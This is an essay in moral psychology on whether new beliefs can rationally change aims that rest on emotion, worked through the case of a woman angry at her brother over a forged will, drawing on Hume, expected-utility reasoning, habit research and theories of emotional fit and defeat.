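# Can beliefs rationally change aims that rest on emotion? Reasons, feelings, and the difference between ends and means

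## What is an emotionally grounded aim, and what would it be for a belief to change it rationally?

People pursue many of their aims because of what they feel. A frightened man moves to another town; a woman humiliated by a colleague spends a year trying to get him fired. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far reasoning can influence such aims. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacked the old view that reason ought to govern the passions and can overrule them. He thought reasoning can only correct the beliefs that accompany a passion and find the means to satisfy it. Many later writers think he conceded too little to reason, because a person can apparently be right or wrong to feel afraid or angry, and perhaps also right or wrong about what is worth wanting. They disagree with Hume about whether a change of belief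 can give someone a reason to drop an aim that rests on emotion, or can only change how she pursues it.

Suppose Anna believes that her brother Ben forged their father's will. She is angry and wants Ben to suffer. She wants this for its own sake, not to recover the inheritance or get an apology. As a means to that end, she plans to report him to his employer. Her state of mind is common. Hume describes how being injured by someone makes him desire that person's punishment "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself".

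Anna's story involves a belief, a desire and an emotion. Her belief about the will represents the world as being a certain way, and it is true or false depending on whether Ben did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire identifies a desire by its usual effects on how a person acts, feels and thinks. Nora, who desires tea, will typically make herself a cup, and will feel the urge for one if she has to wait. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, discusses an account on which desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, whether or not any particular feeling comes with it. He then asks whether desire has to answer to evidence and truth as belief does, which is very nearly the question about Anna. An aim, or goal, is a state of affairs that an agent is disposed to bring about. Aims are narrower than desires, since a person can wish that last summer had been warmer but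 cannot have that as an aim.

Emotion is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) begins with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. Her fear includes an appraisal of the bear as dangerous, a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a change of facial expression, a tendency to flee, and attention fixed on the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these is essential. Those in one tradition choose the feeling, those in another the appraisal, and those in a third the tendency to act. The last two matter most here, because the tendency to act connects emotions with aims, and a belief might affect an emotion through the appraisal.

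An appraisal is about something. The same entry, following Anthony Kenny, distinguishes an emotion's particular object (whatever the person is afraid of or angry about) from its formal object, the property she implicitly ascribes to that thing by feeling the emotion. The target of Anna's anger is Ben, and the fact it concerns is the supposed forgery. The formal object of fear is danger, and that of anger, on one influential list, is a slight, though philosophers dispute such lists. An emotion is fitting when its particular object really has the property ascribed to it. This is why people can justify emotions as well as explain them. An angry man can cite the contemptuous tone someone used with him, but nobody can give a comparable justification for the way chocolate tastes.

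### Wanting something for its own sake

Reporting Ben is an instrumental aim, which Anna has only because she believes it promotes another aim. Ben's suffering is a terminal aim, which she has for its own sake. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin and wants to save her life, and English uses "want" for both. If he came to think that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her. His wish for her to live does not depend on any such prediction.

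A natural test of whether an aim is terminal is to ask whether the person would still want it if it led to nothing further. The brother would not want to give penicillin if it cured nothing. Anna can suppose that Ben's suffering will bring her no money or apology and will not deter him from cheating anyone else. If she still wants him to suffer, that is good evidence that her aim is terminal.

If someone gives up an aim when she hears about its consequences, that is not conclusive evidence that the aim was instrumental, and the test does not work as a definition. In Yudkowsky's own counterexample, saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so her brother would weep and withhold the penicillin. If a terminal aim had to be one that no consequence could dislodge, then he wanted her to live only because he believed that no black hole would result, which is absurd. He wanted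 her life for its own sake, but other things he cared about outweighed it.

A new belief can lead someone to stop pursuing an aim without changing the aim itself. Suppose that Anna abandons her campaign on learning that Ben's disgrace would kill their mother. She may want Ben to suffer as much as before, but want even more for her mother to live. Many apparent cases of a belief revising a terminal aim are probably like this.

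The test has two other weaknesses. First, if a person wants something both for its own sake and as a means, a truthful "yes" reveals only the first. Second, people are bad at answering it. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that she wants less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. Yudkowsky doubts that we even store the history of how we came by our values. We have to reconstruct it from imagined dilemmas, and we make mistakes.

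A sceptic might say that Anna really wants relief from her own anger. Yudkowsky considers a philosopher who similarly claims that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. He replies that someone who cared only about her own states of mind would be indifferent between any two futures in which those states were the same. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck is clearly not indifferent in that way. The same reply suggests asking whether a convincing false report of Ben's ruin would serve Anna as well as his ruin. If it would, relief was her terminal aim all along and Ben's suffering was a means to it, so ordinary evidence about what relieves anger could change her mind. The case is harder if she would feel cheated by the false report.

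The phrase "for its own sake" can also lead people to confuse how a person values a thing with what kind of value the thing has. Korsgaard (1996) separates the two in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay first published in 1983. A person may value a thing as an end or as a means, and the thing may have its value in itself or get it from another source. These distinctions are independent, so something valued as an end may still get its value from another source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports her example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake although its goodness depends on the part it plays in our lives. Shelly Kagan suggests something similar about the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

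Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation with amendments, and gives cases in which the way someone values a thing doesn't match the value it has. A miser values money for its own sake, though money is valuable only for what it buys. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though Langton says the bear has no value at all. She also describes an attitude that the contrast between ends and means leaves out. A husband may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for itself or for its effects. Anna might want her father's desk in the same way.

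The fact that Anna wants Ben's suffering for its own sake does not show whether his suffering is worth wanting. As Langton reports it, Korsgaard warns that if having value in itself were just being somebody's end, then whatever anyone pursued as an end would be good. Anna could then never discover that revenge is not worth wanting, because her wanting it would make it worth wanting. Keeping the distinctions apart allows for such a discovery, but does not prove that there is anything to discover.

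### Three senses of "grounded"

Saying that Anna's aim is "grounded in" her anger may mean that anger produced it. She had no wish to harm Ben until she became angry. But an aim can last longer than its cause. Ten years later, Anna might feel little about the will and still be trying to ruin Ben out of habit or pride.

It may instead mean that anger sustains the aim, so that the aim would fade if the anger did. An emotion can sustain an aim that it did not produce. Anna might have set out to expose Ben out of fairness to a cousin who also lost out under the will, and only later come to need her anger to keep going.

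Both of those are claims about causes. In the remaining sense, the anger justifies the aim, or Anna thinks it does. Asked why Ben should suffer, she says that she has every right to be furious. She may be right about that, because Ben did forge the will and forging it was a serious wrong. But anger can be an entirely fitting response to a wrong even when the aim that comes with it is bad, so she needs a further argument to show that he should suffer, or that she should be the one to make him suffer.

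An emotionally grounded aim has at least one of these connections with an emotion, and a new belief can affect one connection while leaving another in place. If Anna learns that the will was genuine, she immediately loses any justification that her anger gave her aim, but whether she still has the aim depends on her psychology.

### Giving a reason and merely causing a change

A belief can end an aim without giving any reason against it. Suppose Anna hears that her daughter has been in an accident and, over the following weeks, loses all interest in punishing Ben. The news caused the change, but it has no bearing on whether Ben ought to suffer.

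A harder case is one in which a doctor tells Anna that her anger is damaging her heart. This seems to give her a reason to calm down, but it is not evidence that Ben did nothing wrong. The encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value describes an extreme version, in which an evil demon threatens you with severe suffering unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you an excellent motive to value the demon, but it doesn't make him more valuable. Philosophers call this "the wrong kind of reason problem", and they have not agreed on how to solve it. A rough criterion is enough for Anna's case. A belief changes her aim rationally when what she believes counts for or against the aim, or against the emotion that she takes to justify it, and the aim changes because of that. An aim is reasons-responsive if it is disposed to change in this way.

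"Rationally" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes whether a person's attitudes cohere with one another from what she has reason to do. Someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, when it contains petrol. Her intention to mix the drink coheres with her other attitudes, but on at least one standard theory she has no reason to mix it. Before any discovery, Anna may be in a similar position. Her anger, aim and plan cohere, but if the will was genuine, Ben has done nothing to deserve any of it. She need not have been irrational up to that point. We still need to explain what mistake, if any, she makes by carrying on after the discovery.

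The possible mistakes can be classified using a second pair of terms, from *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Rhyss wrote with Helena Ward and Jen Semler. "Means-rationality" is adopting suitable means to an end, and "ends-rationality" is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. The paper concerns whether a rational agent would protect its goals from change, but the terms apply to anyone. In the online discussion of the paper, Rhyss points out that an agent might abandon a terminal goal in ways other than through ends-rationality. Anna's loss of interest after the accident is one example. Everyone agrees that people can be more or less means-rational, but it is much more controversial whether ends-rationality exists, over and above having desires that fit together.

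The usual starting point is Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He allowed only two senses in which we can call a passion unreasonable. Either it rests on the supposition that something exists which does not, or the person acting on it chooses means that are insufficient for her end because she has misjudged causes and effects. Even then, he adds, the judgment is unreasonable, strictly speaking, and not the passion. He was optimistic that correcting the judgment would change the passion. I may long for a fruit because I think it delicious, he writes, but once you convince me of my mistake the longing stops.

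Anna makes three discoveries that could change her aims. First, she learns that reporting Ben would not work, because his employer already knows about the accusation and does not care. This belief is about means and falls under the second of Hume's two senses. It removes her reason to file the report but not her wish that Ben should suffer.

In the second, a handwriting expert satisfies her that the will was genuine. This is a belief about the emotion's object, and it falls under Hume's other sense because the injury never happened, even though Ben exists. The discovery is more fundamental than the news about the employer because it removes the thing she was angry about, and with it whatever her anger contributed to justifying a terminal aim.

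In the third case, she comes to believe that revenge is not worth wanting. This belief about worth is easy to confuse with a factual discovery. She might learn that revenge would not make her feel better, which concerns means, or that Ben acted under threat, which concerns the object of her anger. In the pure version of this case, she has no factual error left to correct. She knows that Ben forged the will and that reporting him would ruin him, and she now judges that his suffering is not worth wanting.

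Hume's two senses do not cover this. When a passion involves no false supposition and no insufficient means, Hume says, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it", and he applies this even to preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality describes two families of theory that differ on this point. On a desire-based theory, what Anna has reason to do depends on which actions would best satisfy her strongest present desires taken as a whole. She might still find that she wants peace in the family more than revenge, but she would then be learning something about herself. On a value-based theory, the ends she has reason to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of her desires, so her new belief could be correct and her old aim a mistake.

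Hume also offered an explanation of why people feel sure that they have reasoned themselves out of such an aim. Some passions, such as benevolence, are so calm that we notice them mainly by their effects and easily mistake them for reason. If Anna no longer wants revenge after an evening's reflection, he would say that another passion has overcome her wish for it.

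## How do beliefs change an aim held only as a means, and when does that fail?

When Anna learns that Ben's employer already knows about the accusation and does not care, she has no reason left to report him. Some simple arithmetic makes it clear what has changed and what has not. Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, describes an idealised decision-maker with four components. There is a list of possible outcomes and a list of available actions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which represents how much the decision-maker wants it. A conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome, supposing that she takes a particular action. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of every outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the results. In symbols,

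EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O),

where A is an action and the sum runs over all the outcomes O. The decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

In the case of the sister with pneumonia, her brother assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of surviving with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3, so he gives it. Now suppose he comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and going without it cures it. If the two probabilities swap, he withholds the drug, but he still assigns 1 to her living. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental value is "strictly dependent on beliefs-of-fact given a fixed utility function".

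Utilities belong to outcomes and expected utilities belong to actions, but the two are easy to confuse in English. A philosopher who thinks the mother who dies saving her son cares only about her own happiness may fall back on saying that she must have attached great importance to her decision. Yudkowsky compares this to a type error in programming, where someone uses one kind of data as if it were another. Anyone who chooses an action ranks it above the alternatives, so we can't tell from that ranking which outcome the mother wanted.

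Suppose Anna assigns a value of 1 to Ben losing his job and 0 to his keeping it. Reporting him takes time and is unpleasant, which subtracts 0.1 whatever the outcome. She initially believes that he has a 0.05 chance of losing his job if she does nothing and a 0.6 chance if she reports him. Reporting scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.05, so she plans to report him. Then she learns that a report would leave the chance at 0.05. Reporting now scores 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, while doing nothing still scores 0.05, so she drops the plan. She would also have dropped it on learning that the chance after a report was anything below 0.15, because reporting scores higher than doing nothing only if it raises the chance of dismissal by more than 0.1.

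She still wants revenge as much as before. Ben's dismissal is worth 1 to her in both calculations, and if a friend told her about a more effective way to get him dismissed, she would use it.

The utilities stay the same because the model holds them fixed, so their constancy is not evidence that facts never alter terminal aims. The utility of 1 that Anna assigns to Ben's dismissal already depends on a factual belief, since she wants him dismissed only because she thinks he would suffer. *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt 2009) describes the familiar view that an end like this is merely intermediate. If Anna learned that Ben would be glad to go, the 1 should fall too, so we can treat it as fixed only while we ignore such discoveries. Richard Jeffrey's measure of desirability makes belief and desire even harder to separate, because on his measure the value of a prospect depends on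 the likely ways it could come about.

The arithmetic also assumes that Anna has settled preferences. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In one study, students chose between two job offers that differed only in pay and holidays. One paid $31,500 with 15 days off and the other $36,500 with five. Later they saw the first offer again and had to name the salary at which a job with five days off would be just as attractive. Most had chosen the better-paid job, but then named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the one with more holiday. If Anna is like these students, how much she minds the trouble of reporting may depend on how a friend asks her about it. Her change of plan after a conversation would then be weak evidence that she had learned something about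 the employer.

Even if Anna's preferences are stable, a score of 0.5 shows only that her plan fits her other attitudes, not that she has a reason to carry it out. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) presents a view it calls familiar and promising, on which whatever counts in favour of adopting an end also counts in favour of steps that would achieve it. This is an alternative to the view that pursuing an end is enough to give a person a reason to take the means. It explains why filing a report loses its support when Anna hears about the employer, because a reason to make Ben suffer can no longer become a reason to report him. It also implies that if nothing ever counted in favour of his suffering, she had no reason to report him, even when she was right that it would probably work.

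In ordinary life, people make this sort of revision easily. Yudkowsky imagines a man who has pocketed his car keys to go and buy chocolate when the radio announces that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The man takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza. Yudkowsky treats instrumental values as shortcuts in calculation. If getting into the car usually leads to getting to the shop, aiming to get into the car saves effort, but nobody would rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it. Yudkowsky says he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. Still, there are several ways in which someone can hear that her means will not work and keep pursuing it.

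### A means to more than one end

The simplest is that it was also a means to something else. Suppose Ben manages other people's savings, and Anna also wants to protect his clients. She thinks a complaint on file would do this even if he kept his job, and she values the protection at 0.3. After the news about the employer, reporting scores 0.05 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.25, which is still better than 0.05. She has taken full account of the news and is right, by her own values, to go ahead.

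One of these further ends can be the activity itself. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, notes that a person may go for a two-mile run both because he enjoys running and because he wants to be healthy. If he learned that running did nothing for his health, he would have one fewer reason to run but might run just as often. Schmidtz contrasts him with Kate, who wants a career in medicine only as a means to prestige. If she stops wanting prestige, she loses her grounds for becoming a surgeon.

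So Anna isn't necessarily irrational if she carries on. But people are good at finding new reasons for what they already want to do, and if she first thought of the clients an hour after hearing about the employer, her friends should be suspicious. They could ask whether she would report a cousin she was fond of who had the same job and history. If she would not, the clients' savings are probably not worth 0.3 to her, and she is about to go to trouble for very little of what she wants. That would be a failure of means-rationality, which she would have hidden from herself with a respectable argument.

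### Habit

Anna might instead carry on out of habit. Psychologists test for habit in animals by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether the animal stops working for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned some of the rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the others to dislike the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without receiving any food, those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

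Because no food arrived during the test, these rats could not learn from it that pressing the lever now brought something unpleasant. On the usual interpretation, they combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food (psychologists study how such dislikes form under the name "incentive learning"). Anna does much the same when she drops her plan, and it is the opposite of acting from habit.

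The evidence for habit comes from rats with much more training. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* how such rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Their explanation is that repetition has linked the response directly to the surroundings, so the animal presses regardless of what it will get.

The same effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. Some had six practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. If practice creates habits, the students with 99 trials should have been more inclined to keep pressing the useless pedal, but they were not. In another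 experiment, participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn. Those who trained for one day pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed about 11,400 times. They then ate as much as they wanted of one of the snacks. Both groups pressed less for that snack afterward, and the longer training made no detectable difference. In a final task under time pressure, they had 27 chances to press for each snack. On average, they pressed about 22 times for the one they still wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

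The researchers do not conclude that people lack habits. Participants in every experiment sometimes pressed for unwanted outcomes, and the researchers warn that longer training might have produced habits. One diary study they mention found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later supported their caution, reporting that people who trained for longer on a game-like phone app did become less sensitive to the reward losing value, although the more engaged users were more likely to keep adjusting to the loss.

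All these tests change how much someone wants the outcome, which corresponds to a utility in Anna's calculation, whereas her discovery about the employer changes a probability. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, examine a test closer to her situation, in which experimenters reverse the connection between response and reward so that responding prevents the reward. A habit should survive this change too, but the test did not detect habit formation in people.

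Participants readily stopped pressing a key when they had no more use for it, so I would not expect habit alone to make Anna file a formal complaint.

It could more easily affect the small routines she has developed around her campaign, such as telling the story of the will to whoever sits next to her at a wedding. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people with a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn in a cinema, but not in a meeting room.

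If Anna is halfway through the story before she notices, she has made a slip. She has not reasoned badly about means, because she has not reasoned about them at all. *The Addict in Us all* describes the general problem as a bad habit getting in the way of a good goal even after a person has settled on it. Anna would be irrational, however, if she noticed, saw that the story did nothing for her, and decided to finish it anyway for the sake of an effect she no longer expected.

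Reasoning can still help with habits indirectly. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* reports that participants in a laboratory study made fewer slips when they had planned a specific response to a specific cue than when they had only resolved not to work for a certain outcome. Although similar plans failed to break smoking habits in another study, Anna might do better to decide in advance what she will talk about when someone mentions Ben than to keep reminding herself that the story achieves nothing.

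### Means that become ends

Suppose Anna has spent two years collecting documents and winning over Ben's colleagues. At first she wanted him dismissed only because it would hurt him. Then she hears that he has come to hate the job and would be relieved to leave. This should lower the value of his dismissal from 1 to almost nothing, but she still wants him dismissed.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill thought that people very often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, yet people come to want it for itself, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill said the same of power and fame. He explained the change by association, since we so often use money to get what we want that we start to want the money itself. He did not think this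 was generally a fault, because life would be "a poor thing" if things that began as means could not become sources of pleasure in themselves. He especially wanted people to come to love virtue in this way, but he warned that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) turned a similar observation into a psychological theory. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job even when high standards lose him money. A woman who looked after an unwanted baby because she feared the neighbours' opinion comes to love the child. She sticks by him when he becomes a criminal and the neighbours criticise her for it.

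The psychologist William McDougall objected to this sort of theory. If means turn into motives through use, our most practised skills should drive us hardest, but nobody walks or gets dressed merely because he is good at it. Allport replied that skills and tasks drive us only while they are incomplete. A child who is learning to walk does it for its own sake, and stops doing so once walking is automatic. Art, science and love are never complete, so they can hold someone's interest for life. He cites experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks even against opposition. On this account, Anna's two years of unfinished work could make her want the dismissal for its own sake, and she might lose interest surprisingly soon after getting it.

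Allport's everyday cases show that a motive can outlast its original purpose. They are weaker evidence that the person now has a new terminal aim, because the old means may now serve a new end. The banker, for example, might want to go to sea because he enjoys it. Mill would accept something like this description, since he thought that whatever we desire for itself we desire as a part of our happiness, and that we would stop loving virtue for itself if having it gave us no pleasure and lacking it no pain. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), objected that Mill could not consistently say both that people want money for itself and that they desire only pleasure. The dispute matters for Anna because evidence that the dismissal would leave her feeling flat bears on her aim only if she wants satisfaction from it.

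She isn't necessarily making a mistake if she has forgotten what the dismissal was for. Schmidtz points out that someone's reasons for adopting an end can differ from his later reasons for pursuing it. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it is hardly plausible that he must therefore lose all desire to write when he retires. Yudkowsky describes a real mistake that looks similar, which is to think that because something is usually good as a means, one is committed to pursuing it even when it will not lead to anything. Someone who has come to want the former means for itself has not misunderstood her plan in this way, because her plan is now different.

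Anna is therefore not means-irrational if she now wants the dismissal for its own sake and takes effective steps towards it, though she would be if she still wanted it only in order to hurt Ben. She came to value it for itself through effort and repetition, as the miser did with his money, and not because any consideration in its favour persuaded her. Whether someone could criticise the new aim itself depends on whether ends-rationality exists. A defender of ends-rationality could say that Ben's dismissal, like the miser's hoard, is not worth wanting once it serves no further purpose.

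### Mistaking a means for an end

Anna may only think that she has changed her aim. Gloor (2015) explains in *Means and Ends* how such mistakes arise. When a means nearly always comes with the thing that makes it valuable, people get little practice at telling the two apart. Someone may feel that biodiversity matters in itself, when in fact he cares about it because it keeps ecosystems stable or benefits people. Gloor suggests testing this by imagining a rare rodent species whose existence affects nothing else, and asking whether its loss would still matter. Means and ends are also hard to tell apart because, as Yudkowsky notes, "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief.

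Anna can use the same method. Until recently she had pictured Ben losing his job and suffering for it, so she should now imagine each without the other. In one case he loses the job and is happier, and in the other he keeps it and is miserable. If she feels cheated by the first and satisfied by the second, she wanted him to suffer all along, and the news that he hates his job gives her a good reason to let him keep it. Her mistake is a false belief about herself, which need not be irrational, since the evidence was hard to interpret, but it prevents her from responding to information that bears on what she wants.

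Such mistakes also make disagreements look deeper than they are. Yudkowsky thinks that people who disagree only about whether banning guns reduces crime often conclude that their opponents do not care about human life. If Anna's cousin thinks that reporting Ben is pointless, Anna may think he is on Ben's side, even though he is as angry as she is and just expects the report to fail.

People sometimes have a motive for presenting a means as an end. If Anna says that she wants Ben dismissed because it will hurt him, her cousin can argue that it won't. If she says that she simply wants him dismissed, he has no prediction to refute. This may be a sensible way to end a tiresome conversation, although it isn't honest. It becomes irrational when she tells herself the same thing, because she then keeps putting effort into a plan while refusing to find out whether it gets her what she wants.

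If Anna pretends for long enough that she wants Ben's dismissal for its own sake, she may end up really wanting it that way. Allport mentions a professional hostess who grows fond of a role she once found irksome and is unhappy without it. If Anna's aim changed in the same way, her cousin's predictions would no longer give her a reason to stop.

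## Can an emotion be supported or undermined by reasons?

So far, Anna's new beliefs have been about what a report to Ben's employer would achieve. The handwriting expert tells her that the will is genuine, so what she is angry about never happened. This gives her a reason to stop being angry only if there can be reasons for or against anger. Hume thought that passions represent nothing and so cannot be false, but many contemporary philosophers of emotion disagree.

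Some philosophers think that an emotion can fail to fit its object, as grief does if the person mourned turns out to be alive. Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, imagines someone who panics and screams at the sight of fluffy bunnies, perhaps because of a hypnotic suggestion. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, discusses the view that danger is a probability of damage or harm to something of value. On that view, the panic does not fit the bunnies, because they pose almost no such risk.

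An emotion can also be of the right kind but the wrong strength. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call these two aspects of fit "shape" and "size". In *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, Na'aman explains that regret over spilt milk has the wrong shape if the milk is still in the bottle. If the milk has spilt, some regret fits, but crying is too much because it is only milk. If Anna found that Ben had forged only a clause leaving him the garden tools, some anger would still fit, though probably not enough to justify a year-long campaign.

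### Judgement, perception or attitude

Philosophers who agree on this still disagree about what an emotion is, and so about how a belief can bear on one. In *Emotions and Choice* (1973), Solomon asked whether we choose our emotions and are responsible for them, and he summed up his theory in the slogan that emotions are judgements. Martha Nussbaum later defended a theory of the same type, on which to grieve is to judge that someone central to one's life has gone. Kimbrough notes that philosophers of this school follow Aristotle in thinking that an angry person judges that someone has wronged her.

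If emotions involve judgements, a belief can count against an emotion. On this view, Anna's anger is, or at least includes, the judgement that Ben wronged her by forging the will. When the expert shows her that Ben did not forge it, she has the same reason to give up her anger as to give up any other false judgement. If she accepts the report and stays angry, she contradicts herself.

Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet compare emotions to perceptions instead, partly because people who still fear what they know to be harmless do not seem to contradict themselves. On this view, Ben's conduct strikes Anna as wrong, much as a straight stick half under water looks bent to her. Beliefs bear on such an experience less directly. Learning about refraction gives her a reason not to trust her eyes, but it does not make the stick's bent appearance irrational.

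Comparing emotions to perceptions creates a difficulty, because people ask each other for reasons for being angry but not for seeing a stick as bent. Tappolet replies that our emotional systems are plastic. If people can gradually learn to respond differently, it makes sense to criticise their anger even though it would be pointless to criticise their eyesight. She also discusses the objection that an emotion's content depends more on a person's other mental states than a perceptual theory can allow. Someone might raise this objection about Anna, who never saw Ben forge anything and whose anger would not be about anything without her belief that he did.

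Deonna and Teroni, in *The Emotions*, treat an emotion as an attitude towards something that the person already believes, sees, remembers or imagines. Believing that it will rain and doubting that it will rain are different attitudes towards the same thought. Similarly, Anna could be angry that her brother forged a will, or ashamed of it. Her belief supplies what the emotion is about, and her anger is her attitude towards it, which includes feeling ready to oppose him. Mueller (2021) argues that some awareness of value must come before the emotion, and that anyone who thinks emotions have objects has to accept this. On this view, Anna must register the forgery as a wrong before she can be angry about it. On theories of this type, her belief and the evidence for it support her anger roughly as premises support a conclusion.

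All these philosophers can agree that if the will is genuine, Anna's anger does not fit. They disagree about what has gone wrong if she accepts the expert's report and stays angry. According to Solomon's theory, she holds contradictory judgements. According to Tappolet's, she is more like someone who still sees the stick as bent, except that she may be able to change how things strike her. If Deonna and Teroni are right, she resembles someone who keeps a conclusion after giving up her only premise for it.

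### How evidence defeats an emotion

Epistemologists call new evidence a defeater when it removes a belief's justification. *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (2016) gives the example of Bob, who has good evidence that all swans are white and then learns of a black one. This new evidence is a rebutter, because it supports the opposite of what he believed. In *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief*, presented at Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium* in February 2026, Schechter argues that evidence can defeat emotions in the same ways it defeats beliefs. He discusses rebutters, undercutters and higher-order defeaters.

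The expert's report rebuts Anna's anger because it supports the view that Ben did not do what she is angry about. Learning that their father's hands shook too badly to hold a pen, and that he asked Ben to sign for him, would also rebut her anger. Ben would still have signed the will, but he would not have wronged her.

Now suppose that Anna heard the story from a former clerk of the family solicitor, and then learns that he was fired for inventing gossip about clients. This discovery is an undercutter. It removes her reason to trust the clerk's story without giving her evidence that the will was genuine, since a liar sometimes tells the truth. She no longer has a good reason to be angry. If she then found sheets of practice signatures in Ben's desk, she would have one again. If she had instead received a convincing report from the expert, the same sheets would not be enough, because she would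 also have to explain why the expert was wrong.

A higher-order defeater would call Anna's own judgement into question. Suppose she detected the forgery herself by comparing the will with old letters, and her doctor then tells her that the tablets she was taking make people suspicious and quick to take offence. This is not evidence about Ben's honesty or the letters, and she may have compared the documents perfectly. But she now has a reason to doubt that she would have noticed a mistake, so she should look again when the tablets have worn off, or ask someone calmer to look. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence always removes a person's justification. On some views, Anna might still have good grounds for her anger if the letters really were conclusive.

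Evidence can count against Anna's anger without defeating a belief about what Ben did on which the anger depended. Suppose that Ben admits the forgery, so that she has no doubts about the facts, and that the tablets make people furious over trifles. She then has a reason to distrust the strength of her anger but no reason to revise her account of what he did. A judgement theorist can reply that she should still doubt her belief that his conduct was outrageous. Someone who thinks of anger as a perception or an attitude can say that the evidence counts against the anger directly. According to Schechter, beliefs and emotions are alike in these respects because defeat concerns whether a mental state is fitting.

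Evidence can also defeat fitting emotions. Fritz (2022), in *Encroachment on Emotion*, describes Akari and Bashir, who are each angry because they believe a co-worker has wronged them. Akari is right, but Bashir has received misleading evidence. His anger is unfitting but warranted, which means that it would fit if the world were as his evidence suggests. Misleading evidence can justify a false belief in the same way. If the will is genuine, Anna was in Bashir's position until she heard from the expert. If Ben did forge it, and she has learned only that the clerk was a liar, her anger is fitting but no longer warranted.

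### Reasons of the wrong kind

Anna's husband might accept that Ben forged the will and still urge her to calm down, because her anger achieves nothing and is unkind to her mother, who has to listen to it. He may be right about both, but that doesn't show that Ben did nothing wrong. Na'aman illustrates D'Arms and Jacobson's view of such cases with a cruel joke, which may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it, and with the story of his own sad childhood, which is not amusing whether or not it would be wrong to laugh. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion does not fit from the fact that it is wrong to feel it. According to a review of their 2023 book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they do not think that virtue is a test of fit either, since a virtuous person may not be amused by a racist joke that is in fact funny.

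A person can also have a practical reason to overcome an emotion that fits the situation. Na'aman imagines meeting a bear in a dark alley. The bear will probably leave him alone if he keeps still, but his fear makes him tremble. He has an excellent reason to overcome his fear, although it fits the situation perfectly.

However, some moral considerations do bear on fit. If Ben wronged Anna, that moral fact makes her anger fitting. Practical considerations may also affect warrant. Fritz asks whether someone has enough evidence to warrant anger if her evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that her cousin has wronged her, and notes that the likelihood of the wrong does not seem to settle this. Some epistemologists think that how much evidence a person needs for a belief can depend on what is at stake. Fritz argues that people who accept this should, by default, accept something similar about emotions.

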